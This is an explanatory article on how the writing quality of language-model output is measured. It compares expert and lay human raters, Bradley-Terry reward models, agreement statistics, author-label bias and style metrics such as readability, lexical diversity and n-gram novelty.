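# Measuring the quality of a language model's writing, and why human raters and style metrics disagree

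## What writing quality means and what is used to measure it

Writing quality is how good a text is as prose for its purpose and readers, apart from whether its facts are right. Measuring it has become a practical problem because language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce a good deal of what people read. By late 2024, they had written or helped write roughly 10 to 24 percent of the text in consumer complaints, corporate communications, job postings and United Nations press releases, according to figures cited in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025). A paragraph can't be checked by running tests, as a computer program can, so evaluators ask people or another model to judge it, or compute statistics from the text. These methods often give different results.

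Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked trained writers and language models to imitate well-known authors in short passages. They then showed judges pairs of passages, one human and one machine, without saying which was which. In one pair, about a man named Kant who sends a defensive email to his family, friends and coworkers, two raters disagreed about the second passage's informal style. An expert rater, meaning a judge with professional training or publication in writing, chose that passage for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice" and thought its internet slang made Kant believable. A lay rater, meaning a judge without such training, chose the first passage. This rater had to reread the second and found its conversational style hard to follow.

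When the models worked from prompts alone, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while lay raters preferred it in 44.0%. The two groups sometimes agreed. On an imitation of the novelist Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay rater picked the same passage, and both quoted its imagery.

### Four things that "quality" covers

Part of the trouble is that the word covers at least four properties, and a text can have one without the others.

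Correctness means following the rules of grammar, spelling, punctuation and usage. It depends less on the reader than the other three do, but it still depends on the kind of text. The slang that the expert admired in the Kant passage would be a mistake in a contract.

Readability is how easily a reader takes in a text. The usual formulas estimate it from features a computer can count. Flesch-Kincaid, for instance, converts sentence length and syllables per word into an American school grade. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, applied it to 30 texts of six kinds and found that news writing scored at grade 12.2, while openings by Toni Morrison, Virginia Woolf and three other novelists averaged 7.2. The sample is small, but Flesch-Kincaid gives any text with short words and sentences a low grade, even if the text is hard to understand. Morrison's *Beloved* begins "124 was spiteful", which gets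 a low grade, but a first-time reader can't yet know that 124 is a house. Readability also depends on what the reader already knows, which the formula doesn't measure.

Writing teachers mostly talk about craft, meaning voice (the sense of a particular person speaking), imagery, and subtext (what the writer leaves unstated for the reader to infer). It is easier to point out where craft is missing than where it is present. In an imitation of the French memoirist Annie Ernaux, the narrator remarks that the hallmarks of the working class "were written all over my face". Two experts objected that the passage explained what the characters' behaviour had already made plain. Chakrabarty and colleagues list this kind of unnecessary exposition, along with cliché and purple prose, among the recurring faults of machine text. Whether a given feature counts as good craft depends heavily on the purpose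 of the writing. One lay rater asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", which would be a fair complaint about most prose, but Wallace is famous for long sentences.

Originality is how much a text differs from what others have already written, so it depends on which texts it is compared with. A phrase that an editor has seen many times may be new to someone who reads two novels a year. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) approximates originality by how improbable a text is under a small language model. This is a reasonable but limited measure, because a string of random words would also score as highly original.

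These properties conflict with one another. Moëll contrasts the rhetorical tradition, which values clarity and appropriateness, with literary criticism that values complexity and originality, and notes that no single theory reconciles them. So a rater who must say which of two passages is "better written" has to decide how much weight to give each property, usually without noticing. The expert and the lay rater of the Kant passage may have seen the text similarly and differed only in how they weighted its properties.

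### People, metrics and automated judges

The two main forms of human judgment are scoring each text on a scale and choosing the better of two texts, which is called a pairwise preference. Pairwise preferences are popular because raters don't have to decide what each score means.

A style metric is a number computed from the text alone. Marco and colleagues use 17 of them, including average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and how far the emotional tone swings over a story. Metrics are easy to compute, and anyone can recompute them. But they only describe the text, so using them to judge its quality requires a further argument.

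Automated judges assess the quality of a text. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare texts. A reward model is a more specialised model that developers train on preferences to score new texts.

Developers use reward models in preference training as well as in evaluation. Preference training is the stage at which they push a language model towards outputs that people like. They usually start with a base model, which has been trained only to continue text, or a version of it that has since learned to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect prompts with two candidate answers each and ask raters which answer they prefer. They fit a reward model to those choices, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Then they train the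 language model by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training moves the model's style towards the raters' taste and can make that style narrower.

The step from choices to scores needs a formula, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every text a score s and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

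P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(sA - sB)))

Suppose text A has a score of 1.5 and text B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88 in 100. In practice, the evaluator starts with the votes and finds the scores that make them most probable. Leaderboards that rank whole models by their wins and losses use the same method.

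The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same votes as any other pair one point apart, so a score by itself does not show whether a text is good, only how it should fare against others on the same scale. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, applies this to reward models, which it calls proxies learned from comparisons, and recommends judging them by how well they predict comparisons they have not seen.

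A second assumption causes more problems when raters are judging prose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model treats each item as having one underlying strength and the observed choices as a noisy reflection of it. Suppose that half of a hundred raters pick text A over text B four times out of five, while the other half pick B four times out of five. The pooled vote is 50 to 50 and the fitted gap in strength is zero, just as it would be for two texts that everybody found equally good. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would score the two texts alike, and the scores would reflect neither group's standard.

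### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability and validity both matter for any of these instruments. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is how far it measures what it is meant to measure. A readability formula is perfectly reliable, since it always gives the same text the same grade, but it is close to worthless as a measure of craft. Human raters respond directly to voice and subtext, but their ratings are less reliable because they disagree with one another.

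Evaluators usually report that disagreement as kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of cases on which raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (p - c)/(1 - c), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For example, two raters might judge the same 100 pairs of texts and agree on 70. If each picks the left-hand text half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.4.

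In a larger companion experiment, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found a kappa of 0.41 for writing quality among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing, and 0.08 among 516 college-educated general readers. The second figure does not prove that general readers chose at random, because kappa can be near 0 even when readers share a preference. If every reader independently picked the machine passage six times in ten, whatever the pair, two readers would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 plus 0.4 × 0.4). That is the chance rate for readers with that preference, so kappa would be 0, yet the preference would be clear given enough votes. The general readers did favour the machine text as a group, and Chakrabarty and colleagues accordingly describe their choices as "a distinct preference pattern rather than mere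 noise".

Even high agreement with human scores is evidence of validity only if those scores are valid for what the evaluator wants to know. In 2012, Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner announced that software scored student essays as accurately as human readers did. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that they never defined writing ability, which both the software and the readers were supposed to be measuring. Half of the samples were one-paragraph responses rather than essays.

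### The essay graders of 1961

Research on measuring writing quality is older than language models. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind many college admission tests, was studying how essays are graded by 1950. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, published that year by its researchers Torgerson and Green, correlated the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. They found considerable general agreement among the readers. They also found three faint groups of readers who graded alike, but acknowledged that these groups might be due to chance.

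For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers didn't try to make the readers agree, because they wanted to see how opinions differ when nobody controls the grading.

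Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the grades of a typical pair of readers shared only about a tenth of their variation.

The authors then found that more than half of the variability in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. The rest included substantial agreement about which papers were better, along with five "schools of thought". The authors found these schools by factor analysis, which they used to identify groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. Haswell (2014), in *Review Essay*, lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. One group of readers gave high grades to papers with good ideas, while another marked the same papers down for their punctuation. The groups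 did not neatly match the readers' professions, and readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

Disagreement about writing can be systematic as well as random, and adding readers reduces only the random part. By the standard formula of test theory, if single readers correlate at .31, the averages of two separate panels of ten should correlate at about .82, provided both panels are drawn from the same mix of people. A panel of ten readers who all care about ideas and a panel of ten who all care about mechanics could each be highly reliable and still rank the papers differently. Adding more readers of either kind would not make the rankings agree.

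Diederich later turned the factors into a weighted grading scale, and the field came to see the 1961 study as the origin of every reductive scoring rubric. Haswell, who had been one of the critics, argues for a kinder reading, that the scale gave teachers a "common vocabulary" for talking through their differences. Both readings fit how people used the scale. A rubric raises agreement by fixing in advance how much ideas and commas count, which is what the study's readers disagreed about.

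Marco and colleagues recently found the same pattern in machine-written fiction. They pooled five existing datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict from the 17 style metrics, with no information about the reader's background, which of two stories that reader had rated higher. They then compared which metrics the classifiers relied on, and the readers fell into two clusters. One was mainly lay readers, whose choices tracked sentence complexity, varied vocabulary and ease of reading. The other was mostly critics and professional writers, whose choices more closely tracked thematic range, sentence rhythm and shifts of tone. Literature students were spread across both.

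This result is suggestive, but weaker than Diederich's 1961 result in one respect. Diederich's readers all graded the same 300 papers, whereas each of the five datasets had its own stories, its own rating form and largely its own type of reader. Some of the distance between the clusters may therefore come from the stories or the forms rather than the readers.

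## Choosing human raters and the question to put to them

Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave expert and lay raters the same pairs of passages and the same question, so their results avoid the main weakness of Marco and colleagues' pooled data. Their experiment is the best example of what happens when an evaluator swaps one group for the other. They also had to make most of the other decisions an evaluator faces, from how to word the question to how many people should judge each text.

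### Expert or lay raters

Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 writers. Of these, 27 were taking or had finished a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American graduate degree in creative writing, and the other had studied for a doctorate in English. Each writer picked an author from a list of 50 and received 20 excerpts from that author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of what the new passage should contain. They earned $75 for writing 200 to 450 words, with no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which made 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 passages from the same prompts.

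In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors from the list. They bought the authors' books, cut them into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, and trained each copy to write its author's excerpts from the summaries. They kept the passage that the human writers were imitating out of the training data. This condition gave another 90 pairs.

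The 28 writers then served as the expert judges, though nobody judged their own work. The 131 lay judges came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. All were college-educated and born in the United States or Britain. Three experts and five lay judges read each pair without knowing who had written what. They chose the better-written passage and explained their choice, and the majority vote decided the result. In a separate task, judges also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation.

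| Question and condition | Expert verdicts for the machine | Lay verdicts for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompting alone | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompting alone | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Better written, after fine-tuning | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Closer to the author's style, after fine-tuning | 81.1% | 80.0% |

The first row shows the split described earlier, counted here as judgments in favor of the machine's writing. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's writing, and the remaining gap between them was small enough to be due to chance. A fine-tuned model wrote the imitation of Marilynne Robinson whose imagery an expert and a lay rater both praised.

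The experts therefore seem to have disliked the prompted text because of the models' default style. The companion experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues supports this reading. Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted passage, the less often trained readers chose it, but general readers showed no such aversion.

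Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but this overstates the result for the prompted passages. If lay judges had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 44% to 56% would still turn up in 150 pairs about one time in six. The preference became clear only in the companion experiment, where 19 general readers judged each of these pairs. They favoured the machine with an odds ratio of 1.82, which corresponds to choosing the machine passage only about 57% of the time.

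The choice of judges also changed which prompted model ranked first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with experts, and GPT-4o did best with lay judges. Experts preferred GPT-4o's passage to the human one in only 12% of pairs.

The written explanations give some idea why. Lay judges wrote 79 words on average and mostly praised passages that flowed well, were organised, or were "easier to follow". They often called a passage "moving" or "powerful" without saying what made it so. Experts averaged 126 words, quoted the text more often, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the characters' motives and whether the imagery served the theme. In one pair about art and city life, an expert and a lay judge noticed much the same thing about the second passage but valued it differently. The expert preferred it for how it unpacked an idea about collectivity, and thought the first passage "rather simplistic".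 The lay judge found the second "very abstract" and its flow of ideas hard to follow, and thought the first set the scene better.

But experts don't always apply expert criteria. In an interview after the study, one writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen easier passages over more unusual ones.

Several features of this experiment limit how far its results generalise. Passages of 450 words are too short to show plot or structure. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old. The fine-tuned model beat paid imitators, who may not be especially good mimics. The researchers left the original authors' own passages out of the quality comparison because judges might have read them or could look them up.

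A subtler problem is that the same experts wrote and judged the human passages. They never judged their own, but they did judge work by people with very similar training. One of them complained that MFA programmes steer students towards a "very specific and sort of odd" way of writing. The experts' kappa for writing quality was 0.41 when the models were only prompted and 0.67 after fine-tuning, while lay judges' kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.22. Some of the experts' higher agreement probably comes from a real ability to see things in a text, and some may come from their shared education. The study can't separate the two, but adding experts from outside American writing programmes would help.

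Surge AI used a broader range of professionals for its leaderboard, Hemingway-bench. Screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors made more than 5,000 blind comparisons of model responses to requests such as bedtime stories, business documents and emails to landlords. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places. The judges' comments are useful because they relate a response's quality to its purpose. One judge marked down a thank-you speech to a child's school for lines like "May it warm your fingers the way your kindness warmed our hearts", which might suit an awards ceremony but not the coffee gathering the speech was for.

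Surge AI sells human annotation to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe that only slow, expert judgment is good enough. Its complaint that people voting on public leaderboards spend only seconds on each choice is plausible, but Surge competes with those leaderboards. The company also picked judges who had scored well on its own platform for evaluating writing. That probably screens out careless people, but it may also screen out people whose taste differs from the company's.

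The choice between expert and lay raters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If writing quality means how good a text is for its purpose and readers, the raters should resemble those readers or know a great deal about them. A panel of novelists has no special authority on a complaint to a landlord, but experts are worth their price for judging literary fiction, or for finding faults that most readers would sense but couldn't name. An evaluator who can afford both groups should report their results separately, because averaging the two figures for prompted text gives a 63% preference for human writing, which describes neither group.

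### Scales, choices, yes-or-no questions and edits

The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of raters. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, experts chose the fine-tuned model's passage over the human's in 62.2% of verdicts when asked which was better written, and in 81.1% when asked which was closer to the author's style. Evidently the experts thought some of the human passages were better written but less like the author. A vague question such as "which do you prefer?" leaves each rater to decide whether to judge quality or resemblance.

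Evaluators also choose whether raters score each text on a scale or pick the better of two. A scale, such as 1 to 7, lets a rater judge each text alone and rate every text in the set as poor. But people use the numbers differently, so one rater's 5 may be another's 3. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, but the preferred text may still be bad. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, since 10 texts make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. Evaluators usually have raters compare a sample of the pairs, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest.

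A third option is to break quality into yes-or-no questions. The best-known example is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues introduced in *Art or Artifice?* (2023) and based on Torrance's older tests of creative thinking. They asked eight writing experts how they would assess a short story, then condensed the experts' 126 suggestions into 14 tests under Torrance's four headings of fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Raters answer each test with a yes or no and a written reason, and a story's score is the number of tests it passes. The researchers chose yes-or-no answers partly because Matell and Jacoby (1971) had found that adding points to a scale made it neither more reliable nor more valid.

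Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Professionals had written 12 of them, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had written the other 36. Three experts judged each story, giving more than 2,000 answers in total. The professional stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while the models' averages ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude. All three models are long obsolete, so these figures are now only of historical interest.

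The method remains more useful than the results. It shows where a text falls short as well as whether it does. For example, GPT-4 did best on the originality tests and Claude did best under the other three headings. Experts agreed only moderately on single tests, with an average kappa of 0.41, but strongly on the total number passed. Kappa was also 0.41 when Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts chose the better of two prompted passages. This is a loose comparison because the texts and tasks were different, but it gives no sign that narrower questions make experts agree more. The total also gives every test equal weight by assumption, whereas Diederich's readers in 1961 disagreed about how much each quality of writing should count.

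Evaluators can also ask professionals to edit a text and then study the changes. Edits show exactly where a fault is and what would fix it. They also provide a pairwise preference with no extra work, since the editor presumably thinks the revised version is better. However, editing is slow, requires raters who can write well, and favours faults in particular sentences. An editor can strike out a cliché, but it is harder to mark where a story fails to have a point. For the same reason, the number of edits is a poor score, since a promising draft may get many more corrections than a dull but tidy one.

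Asking raters to explain their choices is a cheaper way to get some of this detail, and it helps catch raters who aren't trying. In the companion experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues flagged general readers whose reasons were generic or contradicted their choices. They also ran the explanations through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used a model to write them. *Art or Artifice?* cites an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33 to 46% of crowd workers were using language models for their tasks by 2023.

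The companion experiment also excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two 450-word passages in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute, several times faster than most people can read attentively. An evaluator who wants considered judgments should base the minimum time on the length of the texts.

### Telling raters who wrote the text

Most comparisons of human and machine writing are blind, because raters tend to think less of writing they know came from a machine. Chu and Liu found early evidence of this in a 2024 experiment, described in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. They used human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories and sometimes swapped the labels. Readers gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI, whoever had written them. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing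 generated by artificial intelligence* reports a much larger set of 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which an AI label also lowered ratings.

What people say about a labelled text may not match what they do, so a rating scale can show a penalty for AI writing that does not appear in their spending. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people part of a short story, told them that either a person or an AI had written it, and asked how much of their study payment they would give up to read the ending. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), readers told that the story was AI-generated found it less authentic and less evocative but were willing to pay just as much to finish it, even though 40% of participants had said that they would pay less for AI work.

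*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable drop in ratings when a story was labeled as AI-written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each of 254 participants read one of them. Some participants saw the story attributed to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", some saw it attributed to Claude, and some saw no author. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were well within chance.

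This doesn't contradict the larger studies. The gap between ratings under the human and AI labels was about a seventh of the usual spread in ratings. By the standard calculation, an experiment needs nearly 800 readers per label to have a good chance of detecting a gap that small, and this one had about 80. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their study could detect only medium-sized effects. They excluded another 43 people who couldn't remember who the author was supposed to be, although they had seen the label just before reading.

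The label did greatly affect how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. In every group, people who imagined more work enjoyed the story more, though the study didn't establish which caused which. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those who liked AI showed little or no penalty. A small average effect can therefore hide larger ones in opposite directions, and the size of the penalty in any study will depend on who took part.

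Labels also change what raters say about the prose. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reports that evaluators gave opposite assessments of identical features depending on the supposed author. This is a particular problem when collecting written reasons, because the label may have influenced a reason that appears to be about style.

The most informative design varies a text's real author and its stated author separately. Sears and Weisberg, at Villanova University, did this in a 2026 study with 1,682 adults. Each participant read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, with an author label that was sometimes false, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.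 The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written. These readers preferred the AI's text but also liked to think that a person had written it, and a blind test would have detected only the first preference.

Blind comparison is the right default when the question is about the prose. If the question is how readers will receive a book that openly credits an AI, the evaluator needs to show raters who or what wrote each text, and a blind result can't substitute for a labeled one. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own finding that readers preferred fine-tuned text.

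Even without a label, experienced readers may recognise a model's habits and mark the text down for its origin. The trained readers' aversion to passages that a detector would flag could be a dislike of clichés, a dislike of AI, or both. After raters have chosen, the evaluator can easily ask which text they think a machine wrote, and then check whether the preference holds among those who guessed wrong.

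### Public blind tests and the length of the passage

The largest blind test so far is a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson published in the *New York Times* in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared human passages with AI ones, and 54% preferred the AI writing. With so many readers, chance could have shifted that figure by only a fraction of a percentage point. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the result as support for their own.

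The choice of passages is a bigger concern. According to the quiz's description, quoted in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026), the journalists asked AI "to choose an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. The AI, Claude, therefore picked the human passages it would be compared with and saw them before writing. The blogger, who picked the human passage in three of the five pairs when taking the quiz, thought that some of the human samples were not especially good. The blogger also thought that readers of modern American poetry would instantly recognise one of them, and the test was not blind for anyone who did.

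Even experts can differ a lot. The quiz's commentary on the results cited a line from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone", as an example of the clunky phrases in human writing. *hot take problems with ai prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages.

A smaller public test run by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence had a similar outcome. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that 964 people voted on eight stories, some by AI and some by published authors, including Lawrence. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and one came first overall. As a group, the voters identified the source of three stories correctly, got three wrong and were undecided on two, so the blinding evidently worked. But the voters were volunteers who found the test online, and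 eight stories are too few to say much about AI fiction in general.

All of these tests used short texts, and length determines which faults a rater can notice. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) points out that the *Times* passages didn't require sustained coherence and guesses that longer ones would favour human writers. Nobody seems to have tested this with the strongest current models, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Surge AI describes machine-written stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. A passage that ends with the character sitting down can't contain that mistake. One of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers also thought that with short pieces "deprived of context", readers often go with their first reaction, which favours whatever seems smoother.

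The main argument for short passages is that long texts use up the budget quickly. In the Torrance study, three readings of each of the 48 stories came to about 200,000 words, though each story was only 1,400 words long. A rater can also hold two short passages in mind and compare them line by line. Chakrabarty and Dhillon add that a 450-word excerpt isolates voice and style, which a writer has to sustain over any longer work. A reasonable compromise is to compare style using short passages, then use a smaller number of complete texts, at the length people will actually read, to check whether the ranking holds.

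### How many raters

The number of raters needed depends on how closely they agree. The Spearman-Brown formula, which lies behind the earlier calculation about panels of ten essay readers, gives the reliability R of the average of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k - 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, measured as the correlation between one rater's scores and another's. The formula comes from splitting the variation in a rater's scores into a part that all raters share and a part specific to that rater. If r is 0.2, there is one unit of shared variation for every four units of rater-specific variation. Averaging 16 raters keeps the shared part at 1 and divides the specific part by 16, from 4 to 0.25. The shared part is then 1 out of 1.25, so R is 0.8. If r is 0.5, the two parts start out equal, and averaging 4 raters is enough to reach the same R. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 raters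 if r is 0.2 and 9 if r is 0.5.

Weak raters may still be cheaper. The experts in these experiments earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each, while the general readers in the companion experiment earned about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes five minutes, a general reader costs $1.25 per comparison. Sixteen general readers would then cost $20, while four experts would cost $30 for the same reliability. But the general readers' ratings reliably measure what general readers like, which may not be what the evaluator wanted to know.

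For choices between two options, kappa is close enough to r to use in the formula. Three experts with a kappa of 0.41 have a combined reliability of about 0.68, while five lay judges with kappas between 0.07 and 0.22 reach only 0.27 to 0.59. The lay verdict on any single pair in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment is therefore weak evidence. The 19 general readers in the companion experiment, with a kappa of 0.08, reach about 0.62. Their overall preference for machine text is still clear, because it comes from 2,850 votes across 150 pairs. An evaluator who wants to know which of two models a group prefers can use few raters per pair and many pairs. Choosing the best individual texts, or labelling them to train a reward model, requires much more agreement on each text.

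Majority voting exaggerates a preference because it counts a 2-1 split the same as a 3-0 one. The odds ratio that Chakrabarty and colleagues report implies that trained readers chose the human passage in a little under three-quarters of their individual votes on prompted text. Counting only the majority verdicts raised that share to 82.7%. A study that reports individual votes therefore can't be compared directly with one that reports majority verdicts.

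More raters can't make up for too few texts. The Villanova study had about 280 readers for each of its six stories, so it measured the average opinion of those six very precisely. But if one of the three human stories happened to be dull, another thousand readers would only have confirmed that it was dull. Spreading the same readers over 60 stories would have shown more about human and machine writing in general.

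Adding more raters also cannot remove a bias that they all share. Suppose everyone in a pool adds half a point, on a scale of 1 to 7, to any text with smooth, easy sentences. The average rating for those texts will be half a point too high whether there are 16 raters or 1,600. The Spearman-Brown formula does not reveal this bias, because it counts anything that raters have in common as part of the shared signal. As raters are added, the estimated reliability climbs towards 1 while the error stays the same. An evaluator can detect such a bias only by comparing the panel's ratings with something outside the panel. The simplest check is to give some of the same texts to a second panel with a different background and see whether the ranking changes.

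## Computing style metrics from the text

Computing a style metric costs almost nothing compared with recruiting a second panel of readers. But each metric counts something simple, such as syllables or repeated words, and misses much of what readers notice.

### Readability and vocabulary variety

The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses only two averages:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) - 15.59

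The Gunning Fog index adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

These two invented sentences describe the same event. The plain one is "The dog slept by the door until the rain stopped." The ornate one is "Velvet silence cradled one weary hound while heaven wept sorrow."

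| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 10 |
| Syllables | 11 | 16 |
| Different words | 8 | 10 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The ornate sentence is worse because it leaves out the door and makes the reader work out that the weeping is rain. Yet it has a perfect type-token ratio because it never repeats a word, while the plain sentence scores lower because it uses "the" three times. Flesch-Kincaid rates the plain sentence as easier to read, but only because the ornate words are longer. Both metrics ignore word order, so "Stopped rain the until door the by slept dog the" gets the same scores as the plain sentence.

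The type-token ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because writers keep reusing common words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports a ratio of 0.0153 for 8 million words of human writing, while the ten words about the dog have a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is only useful for comparing texts of the same length. A common alternative, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), reduces this problem. It goes through the text word by word, starts a new stretch each time the current stretch's type-token ratio drops to 0.72, and reports the average length of the stretches. A score of 97 means that the stretches average 97 words.

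A model can avoid repeating itself within a text and still use much the same words in every text, so studies can seem to disagree about whether machine vocabulary is varied. The human sample in *Literary Non-Style* contained 122,758 different words, while a machine sample of the same size contained only 46,260. But *Human vs. LLM Creativity* measured variety within texts using MTLD and reports an average of 191 for machine texts in one group, compared with 97 for human texts. An evaluator should state whether a variety score describes single texts or a whole collection.

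Even within a single text, a more varied vocabulary isn't always better. A writer who calls the same animal a dog, a hound and a canine companion in successive sentences will raise the text's MTLD but probably annoy the reader.

### Predictability and the novelty of word sequences

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it. If a language model assigns a word a probability P, the word's surprisal is -log P. Perplexity summarises surprisal over a whole text. To calculate it, multiply the probabilities of all N words, take the Nth root and invert the result. Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

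How predictable a text appears depends on which model supplies the probabilities. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles and scored both versions with OPT-125M, a small language model. The rewrites used rarer words, but their average surprisal was 6.5% lower because those words were easier to predict in context. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested nine recent models, including Terra, and found that all of them used more unusual word sequences than people did. Their method scored only two or three words at a time, and a pair of words can be rare in general but easy to predict from the rest of the paragraph.

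Low perplexity can mean that a text is clear or trite, and high perplexity can mean that it is fresh or garbled. The same ambiguity affects metrics that rate a text as more creative when fewer of its word sequences, called n-grams, appear in a large corpus. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows a passage that scores 68.5% on one such metric, the Creativity Index, despite containing the phrase "feet carved solitary sonnets".

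Saakyan and colleagues tested this kind of metric against the judgment of 26 professional writers. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from stories in the *New Yorker*, and had two models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 more from summaries of the originals. They chose these models because their training data is public, so they could search it for each word sequence. For each word, they found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in that data and calculated how often the word follows that run. They combined these probabilities into a perplexity for each expression.

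The writers did a close reading, a technique from literary study in which the reader examines small parts of a text to understand the whole. The researchers split each passage at its punctuation marks and highlighted about half of the resulting expressions. Three writers judged whether each one made sense on its own, whether it made sense in context, and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The writers gave 7,542 ratings of 2,514 expressions and also marked 226 creative expressions that the researchers hadn't highlighted.

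N-gram novelty predicted creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for novelty were not judged creative. Some of this was inevitable because writers judged an expression novel in only about 7% of ratings. Even with a perfect metric, more than 70% of the ratings in the top quarter would not have been for creative expressions.

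The metric also missed good writing made from ordinary word sequences. About 24% of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which one writer praised as vivid and foreshadowing. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored high for novelty but didn't fit its context. In the human passages, unusual wording fit the context as often as common wording did, but in the OLMo passages, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit.

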